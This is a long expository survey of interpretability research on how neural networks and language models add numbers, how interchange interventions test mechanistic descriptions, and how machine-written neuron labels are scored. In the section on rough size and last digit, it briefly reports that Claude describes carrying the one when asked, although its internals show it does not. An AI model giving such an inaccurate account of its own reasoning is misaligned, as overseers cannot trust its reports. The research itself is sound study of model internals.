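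The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, and 59 is prime, but a network can do something similar with groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, so a neuron that is active around the answer c is also active for c − 7 and c + 7, and perhaps for c − 14 and c + 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies are active for different groups that also contain c, and with enough frequencies the groups have only c in common. The clock and the pizza also use several circles to rule out wrong answers.

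The researchers tested the theory's predictions. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in trained clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every type tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups instead of approximate ones. The researchers also replaced the neurons' activity with simple fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and this did not reduce accuracy across most training settings. The later layers of Transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave.

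If this is right, "these two networks add differently" can be true of the steps that combine a and b on a single circle, while "these two networks add in the same way" is true of how each whole network combines its circles. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. They place the shared procedure at the top of Marr's three levels, the level of the problem. It seems to belong lower, as a coarse description of the procedure, because it describes how the networks reach the answer, and networks could solve the same problem in other ways.

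Whether to use the coarse or the fine description depends on what someone wants to predict. The coarse description predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a new modulus. Only the fine description predicts that, after losing a circle, a pizza network will make errors that depend on a − b, while a clock network's errors will not depend on it.

### Rough size and last digit

Language models learn ordinary addition, which has no modulus, as a by-product of training on text. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which reported the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also includes an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 contributing to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number that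 ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 contributing to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Claude appears to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do. It doesn't carry the one, although it says it does when asked how it got the answer.

The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one example, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce last digits generally, not just in prompts that look like arithmetic.

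### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three openly available models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the representation combines a straight line with four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 places. They call this structure a generalised helix because a line combined with one circle makes a helix. Short periods are useful in base 10 because a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones and a period of 10 gives the last digit.

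To check that the models use this structure, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation on that number with a reconstruction of the activation for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. The complete original activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and a reconstruction from the helix alone, which uses nine quantities, raised it by 7.21. Nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method for summarising data raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

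According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J first copies the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly through attention heads in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. They take this to be the clock procedure, but acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the blocks combine the two helices into one, which is the step where the clock and pizza procedures differ. Their evidence that GPT-J represents numbers and sums on a helix is strong, but their evidence that it adds by the clock procedure is much weaker. They accept that the clock might be only one of several methods working together.

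Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. To see which neurons mattered, they replaced the activity of single neurons with activity from a different problem. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of these follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to types of rule like this one.

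For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest, though no single rule gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise every sum. They report a faithfulness of 0.96 for the circuit that contains these neurons. This figure measures behavioural accuracy, meaning how much of the right answer's logit remains when the rest of the model is replaced by average activations. It shows that they found the parts that matter, but not that their rules describe those parts correctly.

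### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the level of description is clear. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and it can also help to mark a position on the circle with period 10. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports this reading. It looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features found in Claude, and found single neurons that track the last digit of the sum, the tens digit, and whether the sum is odd or even. It also notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same features. For 36 + 59, the three accounts line up roughly like this:

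| What the model works out | Features in Claude | Helix | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum ends in 5 | "the sum ends in 5" | position on the circle with period 10 | neurons for sums with a certain last digit |
| The sum is in the nineties | "the sum is near 92" | position on the line and the circle with period 100 | neurons for sums in a certain range |

The match is only approximate, and no one has shown that Claude's features lie on a helix. But the three columns are compatible with each other.

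The accounts do conflict over whether the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron raises the logits of some numbers independently of the other neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. On the helix account, neurons jointly build a representation of the sum, which later layers use. If such a representation exists, changing the number it represents should change the answer to match, perhaps even in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. There is no particular reason to expect this if the neurons are a collection of independent rules.

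Different language models may also add in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must need extra steps to put them together. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether circles appear. When numbers span several tokens, the model must compute each output token as a sum modulo 1000, which produces circles. When every number is a single token, several strategies work, and the kind of representation depends on the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights during training. The paper also shows that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in what they have learned to do with them. Finding familiar circles in a new model therefore does not establish how it adds.

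### Six months after August

Earlier research had found that language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent the twelve months on a circle. Months are therefore a natural place to check whether a model adds by moving round a circle, as a clock hand does. If Llama is asked which month is six months after August, the obvious guess is that it moves six places round the circle to February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama works out six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14 by ordinary addition, and then converting 14 into February. Its accuracy also suggests this. The model was always right on questions that don't go past December, such as three months after June, but was right 55% of the time on questions that do. Passing December should make no difference to a model that moves round a circle of months.

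To find where the calculation happens, the researchers looked for small sets of directions in the activations that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, replacing the starting month or the number of months separately changed the answer as expected in over 90% of cases. Just after that block, replacing either input worked much less well, but they could replace the answer. So the model appears to combine the two inputs in that block. Yet they couldn't reliably find a circle of months for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the addition.

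They then moved the result of one calculation into another. They ran the model on "6+8=", took the part of the activation at layer 18 that carries the sum, and put it into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions without intervention. They also took the corresponding part from "six months after August" and put it into an unrelated addition problem, where the model tended to answer 14. This second intervention produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never made the model name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition problem, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

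The model represents the sum itself on circles with periods that suit base 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where some of these researchers work, explains this with remainders. For 6 + 8, the model separately works out that the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. These remainders fit 14, but they also fit 4, which would give April instead of February, so the model needs longer periods as well. The long periods could in principle identify the sum alone, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together on a large circle, so the short periods help the model distinguish 14 from 13 and 15.

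Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons in layer 18. The same neurons serve for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums:

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only those 28 in that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
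| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in a group contributes a small arrow on the circle for that period, and the arrows add up to one that points at the position of the sum. Two of the neurons deal with odd and even numbers. When the researchers switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

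This partly settles the dispute about heuristics. Individually, the neurons look like simple rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found. But in this layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they also combine to compute a position on a circle, which later layers use for several different tasks. "A bag of heuristics" therefore describes this layer's individual neurons well but leaves out how they combine.

The evidence for the circles is weaker than for the intermediate sum. To show that the model uses the circles, the researchers used plain addition problems to find them, then moved the model's position on them while it answered questions about months. For example, for "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the circles about ten times their natural size, and it mostly failed for some questions, such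 as three months after January. Feucht and colleagues infer that these circles alone may not fully determine what later layers do, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

The results for weekdays are even less tidy. The model doesn't seem to count Monday as 1, and the numbering that best fitted one kind of intervention differed from the one that best fitted another. The researchers are confident that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays but do not claim to understand how the model numbers them. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so the findings may not apply to questions such as "four months before July".

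The biggest gap is the conversion from 14 to February, which they observed but did not analyse. Many of the model's mistakes also seem to arise there. When the model answered a question wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, moving its intermediate result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of interventions. Someone who wanted to repair these mistakes would do better to look at the layers after the addition than at the addition itself. The description "it moves round a circle of months" would have given them no reason to treat the addition and the conversion as separate steps.

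## Testing a description by intervening inside the model

Feucht and colleagues tested their account of how Llama adds months by moving a sum from one problem into another and checking whether the answer changed as the account predicted. The same procedure works for any description that names a step between input and output. It gives better evidence about a mechanism than checking whether outputs match, but if the test is done carelessly, even a network that has learned nothing can get a near-perfect score.

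### From a sentence to a swap

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the theory behind the procedure, called causal abstraction. The tester first rewrites the description as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones.

Psychologists study abstract reasoning in children and animals with a task that makes a good example. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation in one pair, same or different, also holds in the other. In symbols, the question is whether (a = b) has the same truth value as (c = d). Suppose someone describes a network that does this task as "it compares the items in each pair, then compares the two results". The causal model is:

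- left = whether a equals b
- right = whether c equals d
- answer = "yes" if left and right have the same truth value, otherwise "no"

Next, the tester maps each variable to some internal state of the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network they built by hand. One neuron holds a − b if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for b − a. The two neurons hold the same number only when a equals b, so together they represent "left".

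The tester then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. During the base run, the tester replaces the state that represents "left" with the corresponding state from the source run and lets the network finish. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Its advantage over setting a neuron to an arbitrary number is that the network produced the inserted state itself when it ran on the source.

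In the base input (x, x, y, z), the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input (p, q, r, r), the left pair is unequal and the right pair is equal, so the answer is also "no". Swapping "left pair unequal" into the base run leaves the causal model with two unequal pairs, so it predicts "yes". The network can't match this prediction by repeating the answer to either input, since both answers are "no".

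A different source can test a rival description, such as "it remembers the item a and works out everything else in one go". If the source is (p, p, r, s), the original description predicts that the answer will stay "no", because the left pair is equal in both inputs. The rival description predicts that the answer will change to "yes", because the swap would in effect turn the base into (p, x, y, z), which has two unequal pairs.

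Testers run many such swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), a high score "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". Most researchers read the score this way, but this reading is safe only if the tester has limited the form the mapping can take.

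### Learning the mapping

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the hand-built one. In a network trained on the equality task, earlier research could not match the variables to groups of neurons, but could find them after rotating the space of activations. To see why a rotation can help, suppose that the sum of two neurons' values represents "left" while their difference represents something else. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a single coordinate that represents "left", which neither neuron does alone.

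A method called distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation R by training. It rotates the activations from both runs, replaces a few coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h_base + S·R·h_source)

Here S selects the coordinates to swap and K keeps the others. Training adjusts R so that the network's answers after swaps match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. The tester then presents this same match rate as evidence. A sufficiently flexible mapping can be trained to produce the right answers even if the network doesn't compute the variable.

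### Turning Austin into Sacramento

When given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the best-known swap in a commercial language model, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or relies on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To test it, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which Claude completes with "Sacramento", and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect this, so the result is good evidence that Claude represents the state and uses it to choose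 the capital. But they also found signs of the memorised shortcut alongside the two-step path, and the swap doesn't measure how much each contributes when nobody intervenes.

This experiment is looser than the swaps in the equality task. The researchers intervened in Claude itself, but the features they used came from the replacement model, a substitute for Claude. They grouped the features by hand and had to choose how strongly to suppress or activate each group, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention has no strength to adjust. They sometimes needed a stronger injection to change the answer when the features were for places that are not American states.

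The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results. They also warn that their way of intervening guarantees some effects on other features, and they give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

### Any algorithm, any network

A mapping can pass the test by performing a computation that the description attributes to the network. Geiger and colleagues discuss an example circuit, which can be pictured as a device with two lamps. One lamp is on when a equals b. The other is on when the final answer is "yes", which the device computes from all four items in a single step. No part of the device indicates whether c equals d. But c equals d exactly when the lamps are both on or both off, so a tester can define "right", the description's variable for whether c equals d, as "the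 lamps match".

To change "left" and keep "right" as it was, the tester has to reset both lamps, and the new setting of the answer lamp is the one the two-step description predicts. The device passes the test, but only because the tester's mapping calculated the answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible in general. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm and any network there is a mapping that gives a perfect score, provided that:

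1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable its own share.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most for understanding the result. If every activation identifies the input that produced it, a complicated enough mapping can recover the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply an activation that produces it. Sutter and colleagues show that Transformers almost certainly meet this assumption before training, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory.

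The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. They therefore checked whether ordinary training could find one. They used a small three-layer network for the equality task and Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for a language task. The language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested on this task has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. Their non-linear mappings were neural networks that can run in reverse.

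| Network | Linear mapping | Most complex non-linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | good in early layers, much worse in the third | near-perfect in every layer |
| Equality network, untrained | lower, and improves with training | over 80% |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | close to perfect | near-perfect |
| The same Pythia model, untrained | far from perfect | near-perfect |

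An untrained Pythia model has random weights and cannot do the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The mapping must have learned the task instead. The non-linear mapping also removed a seemingly informative difference between layers in the trained equality network, where the variables had been easy to locate in the early layers and hard to locate in the third.

One algorithm, described as "it remembers the item a", still scored about 50% with every kind of mapping, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mappings were too weak for it. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it was to learn some of the mappings guaranteed by the theorem. Their point is fair for this algorithm, but the near-perfect scores on untrained language models show that a tester can easily train a mapping that is too powerful.

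Geiger and colleagues recount a much earlier version of this problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, the claim that an object carries out a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The new theorem is harder to answer because its mappings do preserve causal relations.

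Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Testers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that the network represents in some other way, but if they allow any mapping, they will find whatever variable the description mentions.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Several incompatible descriptions can pass even when the mappings are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit in it.

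XOR is a good test because there are many ways to compute it, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A network that follows the first formula should have some internal state that signals that both inputs are true, which a network that follows the second doesn't need.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer when they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. On average, they could read a circuit's neurons as logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activity, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's variables perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

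The 159 mappings are more troubling than the 45,543 explanations because they passed the swap test with a perfect score, while the explanations only had to reproduce the outputs and fit the neurons' normal activity. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network uses or where it uses it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, that agreement doesn't settle where in the network each variable is represented.

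As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These are toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tried a smaller version of the exercise on pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. The problem occurred there too. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

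Some of this variety is harmless because descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true of one circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and notes that every circuit is trivially a description of itself. The clock and pizza accounts of addition can also share a coarser description. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, so most of their explanations do conflict.

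One way to choose between competing explanations is to prefer the simplest. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the most concise explanation that meets a minimum standard of faithfulness. It requires an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part does, which rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to decide between explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Conciseness is a reasonable way to choose which description to use, but it is weak evidence about which one is true.

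### Allowing only linear mappings

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which deals with the worst failure. In their experiments with Pythia, the scores of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as one would expect if the mappings were finding something the model had learned. Even without these results, there is a reason to favour linear mappings, since later parts of a network can easily use information available in linear form.

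A linear search can also fail, as any useful test can. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in written addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more. The researchers trained a rotation so that swapping part of the activation between two problems should swap the carry and change one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. These results don't support the description "the model keeps the carry in this part of the activation", but the model could still represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

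That uncertainty is the main drawback of using only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction represents the symbol and its length represents the position, so no linear mapping can separate positions properly. They knew of no established case of such a non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model. A tester who finds nothing with a linear mapping should therefore report "no linear representation found", which is a weaker claim than "the model doesn't compute this".

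Testers who use linear mappings can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and by experiment, that these mappings can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the tester was looking for. In one constructed task, a mapping that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less likely to do this, but they missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

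Another check compares the learned swap with a swap of the entire activation at the same place. In many tasks the swap should produce the source's answer. The whole activation contains everything the learned part contains, so if the part works better than the whole, the intervention is probably adding something the network doesn't do on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the learned swap had a significantly larger effect than the whole-activation swap at 16,489 of the places it examined inside networks. At 8,800 of these, the learned swap was also significantly more accurate, with a median accuracy of 0.33 compared with 0.16. At 322 places both swaps were right every time, so accuracy alone couldn't reveal the learned swap's larger effect. The check takes little extra work because swapping an entire activation requires no training.

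### Testing on new inputs

A mapping that has merely memorised how to produce the right answers should fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough to test for this, because Sutter and colleagues used them and still got near-perfect scores from untrained models. But when they trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its score was low.

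This kind of test is central to Geiger and colleagues' reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under a strange mapping, because in principle the mapping lets someone control the network. But they don't think this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in untried cases. If a network compares the items in each pair, it should also be able to compare new kinds of items, using the same internal state to represent "equal".

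Research by Huang and colleagues supports the connection. The researchers had a model judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and they used linear mappings to locate the relevant variables. Those variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the task changed in incidental ways, such as a different currency.

New inputs should differ enough from the old ones that a memorised mapping would fail, but not so much that the model handles them by another method, because then even a correct description may fail. The tester has to say beforehand which range of inputs the description covers. New inputs also can't resolve every conflict between explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, and all their explanations already fit those four.

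### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits may look different because of the search that found them, not because of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the same five words again, and the model had to copy the target word.

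The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with three sets of prompts for each. A program then looked for a circuit by removing every connection that made little difference to the output. This produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Anyone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

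Three tests went against that conclusion:

- Connections that the program had found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
- When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the four larger models gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better.

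Two circuits from the same band also differed considerably. In the largest model, they shared about 38% of their combined connections, hardly more than circuits from different bands did. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the program picks one of a set of interchangeable circuits. They call the misleading appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

Finding no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. The prompt's first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models, switching off the attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off the feed-forward blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts. The method detected this difference in all six, and connections specific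 to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This reply works for disagreements over which circuit is "the" circuit, since there is no need to choose if circuits can replace one another without changing the results. But interchangeability doesn't show which algorithm the circuits carry out, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two XOR formulas. Interchangeability also has to be shown in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used a similar functional test and found that the circuits were not interchangeable.

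Two circuits might also be interchangeable only because they share components that circuits for unrelated tasks use too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward blocks, consist largely of the same components even for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. A tester who finds that two circuits overlap or transfer should therefore check whether a circuit for an unrelated task does just as well.

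This method requires considerable computing. Finding the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors, and each circuit then had to be tested on every condition. The results also depend on how the circuits are scored. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in a circuit, including those that the search rejected. Scoring the connections common to all five conditions in this way raised their accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. What replaces the removed parts matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

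Bayat Makou and colleagues studied one family of fairly small models. They got broadly similar results when they repeated the main comparisons on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. They did not look for differences between features inside a component or between positions in the text, so the models could still process rare and common words differently at that finer level.

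### Controls for a swap test

Suppose someone reports that a model "works out the state before it names the capital" and supports this with a high interchange intervention accuracy from a learned mapping. The following controls would make the score much more informative.

1. An untrained network. Train the same kind of mapping, on the same examples, for a copy of the model with random weights. If this copy scores 90% and the real model scores 95%, nearly all of the score could come from the mapping.
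2. A rival description. "It has memorised a capital for each city" is the obvious one here. Choose swaps for which the two descriptions predict different answers, and search for the rival's variables just as hard.
3. New inputs. Train the mapping on cities in some states and test it on cities in others. A different selection of cities from the same states would be too easy, because the mapping could have memorised the capitals.
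4. A stated limit on the mapping. Decide before the test whether it may be a rotation, another linear function or something more complex, and how many dimensions it may swap. If only the most complex mapping succeeds, report the failures of the simpler ones along with the success.

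## Checking machine-written labels for neurons and features

Designing a swap test for one description takes a person some thought, and a single SAE can contain tens of thousands of features. Researchers therefore use a language model to label another model's neurons and features, and usually use a language model to score the labels as well. The scores help researchers decide which labels to trust and which SAEs are better. Several studies have checked these scores, and most found that a high score guarantees less than it seems to.

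### Label, predict, compare

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts, record the neuron's value at every token, and pick out the texts on which it is most active.
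2. Show some of these texts and values to a language model and ask what the active tokens have in common. Its answer, such as "years", is the label.
3. Give a language model the label and a set of test texts, without the values, and ask it to predict how active the neuron is at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real values. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

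More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, less than 1% of the total. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, says that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. It also warns that the labels describe only the texts a neuron responds to, not its effects. For example, a neuron active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences.

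As Feldhus and Kopf explain, many researchers now label SAE features instead of neurons. They have also replaced the prediction of exact activation values with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute. In a test called detection, a language model reads the label and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. Some newer systems propose a label, test it and revise it repeatedly, although *DECODE* (2026) points out that a language model still makes the final judgement.

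*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical current version of this check. GPT-4o-mini writes a label after reading up to 15 of the texts on which a feature is most active. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then reads the label and 100 test texts, and judges whether the feature is active in each text. The feature is active at varying strengths in 50 of the texts and inactive in the other 50, which are randomly chosen. The label's score is the share of correct judgements.

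### A label that fits the ten strongest texts

Suppose that a language model has labelled a neuron "years", and that somebody checks the label on 1,000 texts:

| | Mentions a year | Mentions no year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Neuron inactive | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The neuron may be most active on the 20 texts that mention a year. The ten texts that activate it most strongly will then all contain years, and anyone who looks only at those ten will approve the label.

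To check it properly, treat the label as a prediction of where the neuron is active. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the neuron is active, here 20/50 = 0.4. Recall is the share of active texts that fit the label, here 20/40 = 0.5. (If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of years, the two numbers change places.) The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.44

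A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts makes the label look better. The label is right about 50% of the active texts and about 930 of the 960 inactive ones, or 97%, so it scores about 73%. If the active half comes only from the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly, the label scores 98%. The 30 texts that mention a year without activating the neuron hardly affect either score, because they make up 3% of the inactive texts.

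### All and only the right inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran this kind of check on GPT-4's labels. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, and took each label to mean that the neuron is active on every input that fits the label and on no others.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence containing each one. If the label was accurate, the neuron should have been active on all 20. To find activity that the label didn't cover, the researchers searched a large collection of texts for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each token fit the label. The researchers also checked the test sentences by hand, judged over 95% of them valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

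The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the real labels did contain information. Their average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the inputs that fit their labels. Their average recall was 0.50, meaning that about half of the activity in the test fell outside the labels. For example, the neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

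GPT-4 had given all 300 labels scores between 0.8 and 1, and within this group the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. A score of 0.95 is therefore no reason to prefer a label to one that scored 0.85. The score may still be informative over its whole range.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but be labeled "2000 and 2001". The original test used five of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the error will almost always go unnoticed.

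Some labels are also too vague to test fairly. For example, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves open whether the neuron should respond to 1995. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". A tester has to decide what a vague label includes before calculating its precision.

The second part of the study used interchange interventions to test whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, the researchers would run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the value of a "years" neuron with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

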